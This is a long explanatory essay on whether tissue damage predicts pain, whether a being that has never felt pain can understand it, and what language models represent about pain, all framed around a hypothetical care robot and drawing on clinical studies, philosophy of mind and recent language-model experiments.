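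For slipped discs, at least, the severity of damage doesn't seem to predict pain reliably. *Re-examining the Disc-Centric Interpretation of Chronic Low Back Pain* (Sawaf, 2026) describes a review of 31 studies in which larger herniations sometimes went with more pain, sometimes with less, and sometimes with no difference. The figures above cover only whether damage is present, but a machine that also measured the severity of disc damage might still predict pain poorly.

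Scans are still better than guessing, particularly in younger adults. Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues (2015), in *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration are More Prevalent*, combined 14 studies that compared 1,904 people with back pain and 1,193 without, all aged 50 or under. Disc degeneration was present in 57.4% of the first group and 34.4% of the second. Suppose half the people in a waiting room have back pain. If a machine sees a degenerated disc on someone's scan, the probability that this person is in pain rises from 50% to

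57.4 / (57.4 + 34.4) ≈ 63%.

An extruded disc, in which core material has pushed out through the outer layer, was found in 7.1% of people with back pain and 1.8% of people without it. In a group split evenly between the two, about 80% of those with an extruded disc would be in pain. But 93% of the people in pain don't have one. Bulging discs had the strongest statistically reliable association with pain, at 43.2% of people with pain and 5.9% of those without, but this result came from only three studies. The 5.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the larger review of pain-free people, which found bulging discs in 30% of even the 20-year-olds.

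A small bright spot at the edge of a disc on a scan may be more useful for locating the source of a pain than for detecting that someone has it. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the spot appeared in 49% of cases of disc pain and was absent in 89% of other cases. Yet Brinjikji and colleagues found it in 10.4% of people with back pain and 9.5% of people without. A doctor who already knows that a patient's back hurts might learn something from the spot, but a machine would learn almost nothing from it about whether the patient's back hurts.

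### Pain in a missing limb

Many people who lose a limb feel pain where it used to be. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 datasets on 12,738 people with amputations and estimated that 64% have such pain. The estimate is rough, because results from individual studies ranged from 27% to 86% and none used a questionnaire shown to be valid and reliable for the purpose. A later telephone survey by the same team in South Africa, also called *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, found a prevalence of 72%.

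An amputation is severe damage, so phantom pain is weak evidence that pain can occur with no damage anywhere. But it clearly shows that people can feel pain somewhere other than the site of the damage. If someone felt pain in an amputated foot, a robot looking there for damage would find no foot. *Pandora's Box* lists injured nerves in the stump, overactive cells in the spinal cord, and the brain's failure to inhibit those cells as possible causes. Some people born without a limb also reportedly feel phantom pain, and an injured nerve is a less likely cause in their case.

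Another theory was that phantom pain arises because, after an amputation, neighbouring parts of the brain's map of the body take over the area that had served the missing limb. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed three adults from before they lost an arm until up to five years afterwards. The areas for the hand and the lips stayed much as they had been. This counts against large-scale takeover, but as *Pandora's Box* points out, the team did not discuss whether the three had phantom pain. Both surveys of phantom pain found a higher risk in people whose limb had hurt persistently before the operation. A long period of pain may leave changes in the nervous system that removing the limb doesn't reverse.

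### Pain that no injury explains

Doctors diagnose chronic primary pain when pain lasts or recurs for more than three months, causes significant distress or disability, and no other diagnosis explains it better. Reneman and colleagues give fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and chronic low-back pain as examples. They distinguish these from chronic pain that began with an injury and continues after the tissue has healed. In that second group, a machine would find damage in the patient's old records but a healed wound if it examined the patient today.

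Doctors can't attribute the pain to any anatomical cause in 85% of people with chronic back pain, according to a figure cited in *The usage of a modified straight-leg raise neurodynamic test and hamstring flexibility* (Hermosura, Lohman and colleagues, 2024). The study also tested 32 people, some with back pain and some without. A physiotherapist raised each leg, with the knee straight and the foot flexed, until it hurt or resisted. In this small sample, the test was passable at detecting a squeezed nerve root, as the leg rose to about 58 degrees in people whose scans showed one and about 64 degrees in the others. But it did not distinguish people with back pain from people without it.

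A failure to find damage doesn't prove that there is none. Some chronic primary pain may turn out to come from injured nerve fibres too small for a scan to show. Cohen and his colleagues, who want the definition of pain to require nociception, would encourage doctors to keep looking. The difference between undetected and absent damage has little practical effect for a machine, because its makers can't train it to recognise damage that nobody can yet identify.

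### How the nervous system changes the signal

In the mid-1960s, Melzack and Wall proposed that the spinal cord contains a "gate" that can weaken a signal of injury before it reaches the brain. The gate is in the dorsal horn, the part of the cord where nerve fibres from the body deliver their signals. Activity in fibres that carry touch can help close it, which may be why people rub a banged elbow. The brain can also send signals down to the cord that suppress or strengthen those coming up. Researchers have since revised the details of the theory but still accept that this kind of control exists.

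Attention has a similar effect. A footballer may not notice a gash until reaching the changing room, and a toothache is often worst at night, when there is nothing else to think about. The care robot could reduce the man's pain by talking to him about his allotment while it scraped.

The nervous system can also become more responsive, which researchers call sensitisation. This can happen at the injury, as when chemicals released by sunburnt skin make the nerve endings easier to set off, so a warm shower hurts. Central sensitisation happens in the spinal cord and brain, where intense or prolonged signals can make nerve cells respond more strongly to later signals. Light touch may then hurt, and the tender area may spread beyond the wound. This usually fades as the wound heals. If it persists, central sensitisation could explain why some pain outlasts an injury. That is hard to confirm in a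 particular patient because doctors can't record from the cells in the patient's spinal cord, so they usually infer central sensitisation from how much ordinary touch and pressure hurt.

Expectation matters as well. A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, and Beecher (1955) cites his own work as an example of placebos relieving the pain of surgical wounds. Such pain also fades by itself, so only a comparison with untreated patients can show how much of the relief the placebo caused. Some of it is more than politeness towards the doctor, since drugs that block the body's own opioids can reduce it. (How far placebos change the brain's response to injury is a separate matter.)

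The opposite is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes an experience worse. A nurse who warns that an injection will sting badly may make it sting more. If the care robot announces "this is going to hurt," it could change the pain it is trying to predict. The man should still know what he is agreeing to, so the robot can't solve the problem by keeping quiet.

### Pain as a weighted average

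Some neuroscientists explain the effects of expectation with Bayes' rule, the same formula the care robot used to estimate how bad the scraping was. On their account, the man's own brain is also making an estimate. It combines the pain it expects with the signal from the body, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the simplest version,

felt pain = (a × expected pain + b × signal) / (a + b),

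where a is the weight of the expectation and b the weight of the signal. If the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule sets each weight to 1 divided by the variance, so a vague expectation or a noisy signal counts for less.

Suppose the man expects a pain of 6 out of 10 and the signal from his heel corresponds to 2. If his expectation has a weight of 1 and the signal has a weight of 3, he feels (1 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 3. If the weights are swapped, he feels (3 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 5 from the same wound. In the next table, the signal is still 2, but a reassuring placebo lowers his expectation to 2 or an alarming warning raises it to 8.

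| What he expects | Felt pain, weights 1 and 3 | Felt pain, weights 3 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, after a placebo | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 8, after a warning | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The placebo reduces his pain by one point if he relies mainly on the signal and by three if he relies mainly on expectation. This would help explain why placebos work much better for some people than for others. A robot that measured only the wound would predict the same pain in all six cases.

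The formula can fit too many results. A felt pain of 3 also follows from an expectation of 4 and equal weights, so we can't tell from one rating what the brain was doing. To test the account, experimenters have to measure or manipulate the expectation separately. For instance, they can make a warning light more or less reliable and check whether the light's influence on pain changes as predicted.

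An average also can't be lower than both of its inputs. If a soldier with a shattered leg feels nothing, either the signal had no weight or something stopped it on the way, as a gate in the spinal cord might. And if a blow hurts more when it is unexpected, the formula gets the direction of the effect wrong. It is probably best to treat the formula as a description of some expectation effects, alongside gating and sensitisation.

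### What a damage predictor would get right and wrong

If a machine could predict tissue damage perfectly, its predictions would also be a good estimate of pain from fresh injuries. More than four in five patients in the emergency clinic had felt pain within an hour of getting hurt, and deep injuries were more likely than shallow ones to hurt immediately.

The machine would also be useful for people who feel too little pain. Diabetes can destroy the nerves in the feet, so a person may walk on an ulcer for weeks without noticing. The machine should treat that ulcer even if it doesn't hurt, because it is dangerous. Järvinen, one of the researchers on the shoulder study, told HUS, the Helsinki hospital group, that doctors should still order scans when they suspect a more serious cause, after an injury, or when a patient has serious trouble using the joint.

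The machine would infer pain from long-standing damage that doesn't hurt. Among the 1,204 shoulders that Ibounig and colleagues scanned, 1,165 had an abnormal tendon, but only 126 of those had symptoms. If the machine took every abnormality as a sign of pain, it would be wrong about nine times in ten. If it counted only full-thickness tears, it would flag 96 shoulders, of which 21 had symptoms, and miss 107 of the 128 shoulders with symptoms. Better image recognition wouldn't help, because the radiologists had already found the damage.

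A machine trained to equate pain with bodily damage would most badly fail people whose pain has no visible injury to match, such as a woman with fibromyalgia or a man whose crushed hand healed two years ago and still burns. The World Health Organization's classification of functioning created a similar problem by describing pain as an unpleasant feeling "indicating potential or actual damage to some body structure", and its classification of treatments adopted the same wording. In 2022, Reneman and colleagues warned that, read strictly, this definition would exclude patients with chronic primary pain from the listed pain treatments. A human clinician can ignore the definition, but a machine trained on that equation would apply it to every patient.

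The makers might try to correct the machine's estimates by the type of patient, but doctors have a bad record with such corrections. *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke, 2014) describes a 1959 debate in the *British Medical Journal* over whether blue-eyed people feel less pain. The debate began with a study of 403 dental patients in Melbourne. One doctor recalled that as a student he had always picked fair-haired, blue-eyed children when there were painful dressings to change. Others had long claimed that Black people were less sensitive to pain, which served to excuse abusing them. A machine that learned its corrections from such doctors' notes would also learn their prejudices.

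Evidence from the individual patient is safer, and doctors rely on it even when they are looking for damage. To find out whether a particular disc is causing back pain, they sometimes inject fluid into it under pressure and ask the patient whether this brings on the familiar pain. The test depends on the patient's answer, and it gives false positives in about 9% of patients, according to a review that Zhang and colleagues cite. Researchers have applied the same idea to machines by training an algorithm to read knee X-rays, with patients' reports of pain as the training labels instead of radiologists' grades of damage.

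## Can pain be understood without ever having felt it?

An algorithm that learned to read knee X-rays from patients' pain reports doesn't need to have felt pain, as long as it picks out the painful knees. A care robot has a harder task if it must judge whether ten minutes of scraping would be worth it to a man with a pressure sore. Many people would doubt that a machine that has never felt pain could make that judgment.

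### What Mary learns when she burns her hand

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, retells the story with pain. This Mary has congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition in which a person feels little or no pain from birth. She learns everything about the physiology of pain, works out a cure and takes it. Then she burns her hand. Jackson's knowledge argument, applied to her, has three steps:

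1. Before the burn, Mary knows every physical fact about pain.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns a fact about pain that she didn't know before.
3. So some facts about pain are not physical.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. For the robot's makers, the second step of his argument matters more than whether physicalism is true. If Mary can't learn what pain is like from a complete knowledge of nerves and brains, a robot presumably can't learn it from medical textbooks. Most people share the intuition behind this step, at least for colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

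Mørch thinks what Mary learns is useful, because she also comes to understand why people try to avoid pain. In Mørch's second example, Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it, steps barefoot on a nail. She can immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling in future, unless they have some other reason to put up with it. A scientist who had never felt pain would have to learn this by watching many people. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone like Maya also gains normative knowledge. As Mørch explains his view, they learn why pain is bad and why they shouldn't inflict it on others. If Kahane is right, a robot that has never felt pain could know that people consider pain bad without grasping why it is.

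Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but they think she acquires a new concept for a fact she already knew, not a new fact. They call this a phenomenal concept, and they think a person can have the phenomenal concept of an experience only after having the experience. For the philosopher Brian Loar, having such a concept means being able to recognise the experience while having it. In David Papineau's early account, people use such a concept by recreating the experience in imagination. A robot that has never been in pain can neither recognise pain in this way nor recreate it in imagination.

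Giving the robot a pain of its own would not be enough. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one with coloured chairs and abstract paintings but no view of the sky. Marianna now knows what blue looks like, but she doesn't know that other people see it when they look at the sky. She might guess that the sky looks to them the way a red chair looks to her. Similarly, even if engineers somehow gave the robot an unpleasant state, it would still have to find out whether that is what the man feels in his heel.

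### Using one's own brain as a template

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess at why people often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and could use their own brains as a template because everyone's brains were much alike. They pretended to be the other person and noticed what they then thought and felt. The pretence was not fully separate from their own feelings, so they winced.

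An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't find out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it has to learn a model of people from scratch. They don't claim that this is impossible, and they point out elsewhere on the page that a submarine moves through water without swimming.

Some evidence suggests that people use their own pain system when they see others in pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier, 2017) reports an experiment in which an anaesthetist hypnotised 20 healthy volunteers to make their right hands less sensitive. Hypnosis raised the temperature needed to cause pain by an average of 1.3 degrees. The volunteers also looked at photographs of hands in painful and painless surgical situations. Normally, the painful photographs produced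 more activity than the painless ones in the amygdala, the insula and other areas involved in pain. Under hypnosis, this difference disappeared in the 17 volunteers with usable scans. Their responses to other unusual pictures did not weaken, so drowsiness does not explain the change.

But the volunteers only had to press a button when they saw a left hand. The experiment therefore shows that numbing people's own pain can dampen their brains' reaction to pain in others, but not that it makes them worse at judging how much a hand hurts.

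Our own experience of pain can also mislead us. A light touch may be agony for someone whose nervous system has become sensitised, but a healthy person who imagines the same touch on their own arm will not expect it to hurt. People can correct for this to some extent. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety, in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, asked volunteers to empathise with patients who felt no pain from surgical procedures but did feel pain from a soft touch. This was the reverse of what the volunteers would have felt themselves, yet brain areas such as the insula, which respond to ordinary pain in others, also responded to pain in these patients. The volunteers needed information about the patients to make this correction, and a machine could use that information too.

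### Abilities, public words and borrowed concepts

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow's ability hypothesis is one of the main replies to Jackson. They held that Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room, but gains abilities, such as remembering the experience, imagining it and recognising it when it returns. If they are right, the robot's makers can ask which of these abilities it needs. It has no pain of its own to remember or recognise. Imagining the scraping would help it to predict the man's reaction, but it may be able to predict that without imagining the experience.

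Critics of the hypothesis object that abilities are not the same as knowing what an experience is like. The philosopher Earl Conee describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is unusually good at visualising a shade between two others. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she knows, she can imagine it. But Conee says she doesn't know what it looks like until she does. Whether or not this refutes Lewis, people may be able to understand an unfamiliar pain in a similar way. A woman who has never given birth can partly understand labour pain by starting from severe cramps she has had, but a robot that has never had an unpleasant experience has nothing similar to start from.

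In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked, "Could someone who had never felt pain understand the word 'pain'?" He didn't answer the question there, but asked how anyone could find out. However, his account of how children learn the word gives some support for answering yes. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying. The word is public from the start, because adults teach it by what they can see and hear.

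Wittgenstein uses a thought experiment to show what goes wrong if the word "pain" gets its meaning from a private feeling. He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain quite different things, or nothing, and people could still use the word "beetle" without trouble. So the word's shared use can't depend on what is in the boxes. If "pain" works similarly, a robot could learn the word from when people use it and what they do next, such as fetching ice or apologising.

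One weakness of this reply is that the robot never cried, so it can't learn to say "I'm in pain" as a child does, by replacing crying with "it hurts." It may not need to, since its job is to know when "he's in pain" is true. Wittgenstein also distinguished pain from pain behaviour. When an imaginary critic asks him to admit that pain behaviour with pain differs from pain behaviour without it, he replies, "What greater difference could there be?" The robot would misunderstand the word "pain" if it concluded that stopping the man's groans was as good as stopping his pain.

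In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge offered a different account of how someone can have a concept. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argued that the patient already had the concept of arthritis, although he understood it only partly, because otherwise his belief would not have been a false belief about arthritis. He has the concept because he belongs to a community that uses the word and defers to people who know more.

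*There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (Ball, 2009) applies the same kind of reasoning to Mary. It argues that she already has the concepts of colour experiences because she has learned the words for them from people outside her room. Torin Alter replied that borrowing a concept is different from mastering it, and that Mary masters hers only when she has the experience. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball argues that no appeal to mastery can save the view that there are phenomenal concepts.

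Ball may be right, but the robot needs more than a concept borrowed from other speakers. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis but does not understand it well enough to treat the disease. A language model might have the concept of pain in the same way, if it counts as part of a language community, but tests would still have to show how well it can use the concept. Burge's example is more encouraging about correction, because a robot that only partly understands pain can still let the man correct it when it misjudges him, as the patient let the doctor correct him.

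### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are a real counterpart to Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows everything about colour but has never seen it. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin, in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, explain that most have an inherited nerve disorder that damages or destroys the thin fibres carrying pain signals. As children, they burn themselves or break bones without noticing, and some bite their tongues, lips or hands. Untreated injuries can turn into ulcers and ruined joints. In one form of the condition, patients also can't sweat and have repeated fevers from infancy. Many people with the condition die in childhood because they fail to notice injuries and illnesses.

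Nagasako and colleagues distinguish congenital insensitivity to pain from congenital indifference to pain, in which people detect painful stimuli but don't seem to mind them. One five-year-old girl with indifference grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick or hot water, but was indifferent when the stimulus continued or was repeated. Her nerves looked normal under an electron microscope. Indifference resembles pain asymbolia, except that it is present from birth. Insensitivity is the better test of whether people can understand a pain they have never had, because the pain signals largely fail to reach the brain.

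In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested how 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain judge other people's pain. The patients had shown no discomfort when researchers pricked, squeezed and pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50°C to their limbs and faces. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the patients and a large group of other people then took three tests.

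In the first test, the patients and the other group read descriptions of situations such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how painful each would be for someone else from 1 to 10. The two groups' ratings did not differ. In the second, they looked for pain in people's facial expressions, and the two groups' judgments were very similar. The third used video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder falling on his back, a boxer badly straining an ankle and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. These clips did not show the person's face or any other visible or audible reaction. The patients gave significantly lower pain ratings for these clips, their ratings varied more from patient to patient, and they felt weaker unpleasant emotions while watching.

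The first two results are good evidence against the strongest view, that someone who has never felt pain can't have much of the concept. The patients had a good idea of what hurts and how much, at least as measured by a ten-point questionnaire. They had presumably grown up hearing others complain of pain from dentists and insects. With only 12 patients, the tests could have missed a moderate difference, but not a complete lack of understanding.

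The film results are harder to interpret. Danziger and colleagues warn that people without experience of pain may greatly underestimate it in others when emotional cues are missing. But nobody asked the skateboarder how much his back hurt, so the patients' lower ratings were not necessarily less accurate. An onlooker would have overestimated the pain of Beecher's soldiers from their terrible wounds. The greater spread in the patients' ratings is better evidence of error, because each fall hurt the person in the film by some particular amount, and patients who disagreed widely about it could not all have been right.

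Everyone also filled in an empathy questionnaire, which asked how readily they share other people's feelings. Patients with higher scores judged pain to be greater, whether they were looking at faces or accidents. The other group showed no such relationship. One explanation is that people who have felt pain can easily estimate it from a fall, while those who haven't must work it out, and the more empathetic ones try harder.

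In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without. According to an extract in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), they expected less activity in the patients' anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which respond both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. But *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both areas became active in the patients, as they did in the other group, when they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain.

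If activity in those areas replayed the observer's own past pain, the patients should have had little or none. Danziger's team suggested that the activity reflects how emotionally unpleasant the sight is. The patients might have drawn on other kinds of pain, such as grief or rejection. Patients with higher empathy scores also had more activity in areas along the middle of the brain that people use to take another person's perspective, but the other group didn't show this pattern. In the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger described the patients' empathy as "far from automatic".

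Danziger's team could not measure the amygdala in its scans because nearby bone interfered with the signal, and a replay of the observer's pain could take place there or somewhere else. Similar activity in the insula does not prove a similar experience, since some researchers think this area responds to anything that stands out. People who could feel pain also became more physically aroused when the insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active, while the patients did not. *The Anatomy of Suffering*, a later review, describes people with congenital insensitivity as having blunted responses to others' pain, which fits their reactions to the accident films better than it fits the scans.

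Both studies have a more basic limit as evidence about machines. The patients had human brains and had certainly been frightened, sad and embarrassed. Like Martha with her two reds, they had neighbouring experiences to work from. The studies show that people can understand much about bodily pain without having felt it, but they can't show whether something that has never felt bad in any way could do the same.

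Colour has a similar division between what people can learn from others and what they seem to need experience for. A woman born blind can learn that blood is red, that orange is closer to red than to green, and that drivers should stop at a red light. The psychologist Knut Nordby specialised in colour vision although he saw no colours. But the philosopher Paul Meehl took it as obvious that someone born blind would not know what red looks like, even with complete knowledge of the brain. Pain is easier to learn about from outside in one way, because people wince and cry out when they are hurt but don't react like this to seeing red. However, the knowledge that seems to require experience matters more for pain, because what pain feels like is the main reason to spare anyone from it.

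### What value learning needs from the concept

A machine needs the concept of pain for several tasks, some of which probably depend on experience more than others. One is distinguishing painful cases from others, which the patients could do well when they had words or faces to judge from. A care robot usually has both. It is likely to be least reliable when the person it cares for is silent and facing away, or has advanced dementia and expressions that are hard to read, because its position is then most like that of a patient watching the accident films.

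Stepping on a nail once saved Maya the most effort in predicting what people will do about pain, but she needed that experience only because she had no other information. A machine can learn from a great many cases that people avoid pain. It can also learn when they don't, which Maya could not learn from the nail. If Mørch is right, the machine will still not know why people ultimately avoid pain, but it could predict their behavior as well as someone who does, much as engineers can use the law of gravity without knowing why it holds.

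Ranking pains also seems possible without experience, since the patients' ratings matched everyone else's. But a ranking doesn't settle how much worse one pain is than another, which the robot must know in order to weigh them. Suppose the scraping has a badness of s per minute and lasts ten minutes, while the dressing causes a dull ache with a badness of a per minute for 1,800 minutes, spread over several weeks. If the minutes simply add up, and nothing else matters, the scraping is better for the man when

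10s < 1,800a,

which means that s must be less than 180 times a. Knowing that scraping hurts more than the ache is not enough. A ten-point questionnaire is not enough either. If the robot treated its numbers as true ratios, no pain could be more than ten times as bad as another, and it would choose the scraping every time. So the patients' success on the questionnaire is only weak evidence that they could have made this choice well.

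Experience most plausibly helps with comparing how bad different pains are. Someone who has felt both a dull ache and a blade on raw skin has some idea how they compare, and may feel that no number of minutes of the ache would be as bad as one minute of the blade. If, as Kahane claims, people learn how bad pain is by feeling it, a machine that has never felt pain may have to rely on the judgments of people who have. Doctors often rely on their patients in the same way, since most have never had a kidney stone or a cluster headache, and male doctors have never been in labour.

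Feeling pain doesn't guarantee good weights, however. The doctors who operated on Jeffrey Lawson without anaesthetic had presumably been hurt many times themselves. A nurse whose own scraping was painless might underrate how much the man's hurts. The robot can at least ask him which treatment he would choose, since he has tried both. If he considers only the pain, his choice would show whether his ratio is above or below 180. For a patient who can't answer, the robot would have to use the weights of people who seem similar, and it would have no experience of its own to help it notice when they didn't fit.

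## What do language models represent about pain?

A robot that has never been hurt has to learn about pain from people who have, and language models are trained on more writing about pain than any doctor could read. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Suppose the text is "She picked up the baking tray with her bare hand and". A model will predict the next words better if it has learned that trays come out of ovens hot, that burns hurt, and that people who burn themselves drop things and run their hands under the tap. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, so nobody has to enter these facts. An adjustment that captures something about burns is likely to last because it also helps predict thousands of other sentences.

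A language model might predict many sentences about pain well without having a concept of pain, just by learning that words such as "burn", "blister" and "ouch" often occur together. Such a model would make mistakes when words usually associated with pain describe a painless event, such as a surgeon cutting into an anaesthetised patient.

Researchers can study what a model has learned about pain by asking it to rate words or judge patients' pain, then comparing its answers with people's. They can also offer it a choice in which one option is painful. If they have access to the model's internal numbers, they can look for an activation direction, a pattern in those numbers that varies with whether the text involves pain.

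### Rating words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The words were rated on 18 scales. Seven measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience the thing the word refers to through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

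For each model and scale, the team checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six such results on the sensory and movement scales came from GPT-4. Models trained on images as well as text also came closer to people on the visual scales, so some of the gap may be due to training data.

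Pain involves all three kinds of scale because it is unpleasant, has a sensory character such as throbbing or stinging, and makes people guard or withdraw a limb. If the pattern for words in general holds for pain, a text-trained model would represent how bad a pain is better than what it feels like. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, tested something closer to pain by including a scale for sensations inside the body. They also put each of their 112 words into four sentences, since a word like "table" can mean furniture or a grid of data. GPT-4's ratings matched people's reasonably well.

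Models do even better with emotions. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of around 0.9 between GPT-4o's and people's ratings of how happy, sad or frightening words were. But the ratings varied much less between repeated runs of the model than between people. A care robot with the same limitation might correctly estimate how much scraping a sore bothers people on average, but underestimate how likely its patient is to differ from that average.

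The models in these studies are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. The models still did worst on the sensory scales. In the other test, the models were prompted to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". People often mention feelings and bodily states, but the models mentioned them less and gave more word associations. No model's pattern of which words called up feelings, experiences or other words had a correlation above 0.38 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. Larger models did no better on this test.

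The models have information about feelings that they leave out of their answers unless asked. If someone asks a robot how to treat a pressure sore, it might discuss infection and healing time, and mention pain only when asked about it. Its makers can partly fix this by always asking it about pain. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make the problem slightly worse. Chlapanis and colleagues found that versions without this training were moderately closer to people, though the comparison is imperfect because those versions needed worked examples to do the task.

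### Judging pain from patients' stories

Rating single words is very different from judging how much someone hurts. In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score accounts that 43 people with fibromyalgia had written in Spanish about their pain, its history and its effect on their lives. The model scored each account from 0 to 10 for severity, which included overall suffering, and for disability. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had already scored the same accounts.

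| Typical error, in points out of 10 | Severity | Disability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 against the experts' average | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| One expert against the other | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| Giving every patient the average score | 1.45 | 1.98 |

GPT-4's scores were about as close to the experts' average as the experts' scores were to each other. This is less impressive for severity, because most of the patients were badly affected. A program that ignored the stories and gave every patient the same score would also have been fairly close, as the bottom row shows.

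The model also scored severity too high, by 0.77 points on average at its most predictable setting, although its instructions warned against inflated scores. It rarely gave 5 or less and avoided 10. Subtracting 0.77 from every score would reduce the typical error to about

√(1.20² − 0.77²) ≈ 0.92,

so a good part of the error is a constant lean that would be easy to correct, if it turned out to be the same for other patients.

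The patients had also completed a questionnaire on how fibromyalgia affected them, so the severity scores could be compared with the patients' own reports as well as with expert opinion. GPT-4's scores, at its ordinary setting, had a correlation of 0.43 with the questionnaire results, compared with 0.41 for the experts' scores. This suggests that the model reads such accounts about as well as a specialist does, but that neither can tell very much from them. The patients had also tried to describe their pain as fully as they could, and a care robot would have less to go on if someone in pain said only that they were all right.

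### Trading points for pain

Pain also gives people a reason to choose one thing over another. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether it affects models' choices in the same way. They told models to score as many points as possible in a game, and added that the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain of a stated intensity. In other versions, a lower-scoring option came with pleasure. According to Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, most of the nine models' responses switched from collecting points to avoiding pain or gaining pleasure once the intensity passed a threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro always put avoiding pain first.

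The experiment is based on work on animals. Hermit crabs endure stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one, which is some evidence that they feel the shocks. Keeling and colleagues write that their version is not a decisive test for sentience, because the argument for animal sentience also relies on nervous systems that resemble ours. Jonathan Birch, a member of the team, told Scientific American that a model that reports pain may just be imitating what it expects people to want.

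The objection that models only imitate people is weaker if the question is whether they understand pain. A model that gives up points only when the stated pain is bad enough has learned something true about how people weigh pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rule is cruder, and a robot that applied it to patients would always choose the dressing over the scraping, even for a man keen to get walking.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B as it played a version of this game. The activations perfectly distinguished prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure, starting in the first layers. This is weak evidence that the model has a concept of pain, because the prompts were formulaic and a decoder that only counted words could also tell them apart fairly well. The activations also carried information about the stated intensity of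 the pain or pleasure.

Bianco and Shiller then pushed the activations along the line from pain to pleasure to see whether this changed the model's preference between the digits 2 and 3. Before any push, the average preference corresponded to a 78% chance of choosing 2. The strongest push towards pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%, while small pushes had almost no effect. The model therefore makes only limited use of this direction in choosing, at least at the place they tested.

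### Looking for a direction for pain

Emotions in general are fairly easy to find inside models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found that two models arrange emotions much as psychologists do, separating pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones and calm from excitement. Isolating pain from everything else that is unpleasant is harder. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), first released in September and substantially revised by 31 October, attempted this.

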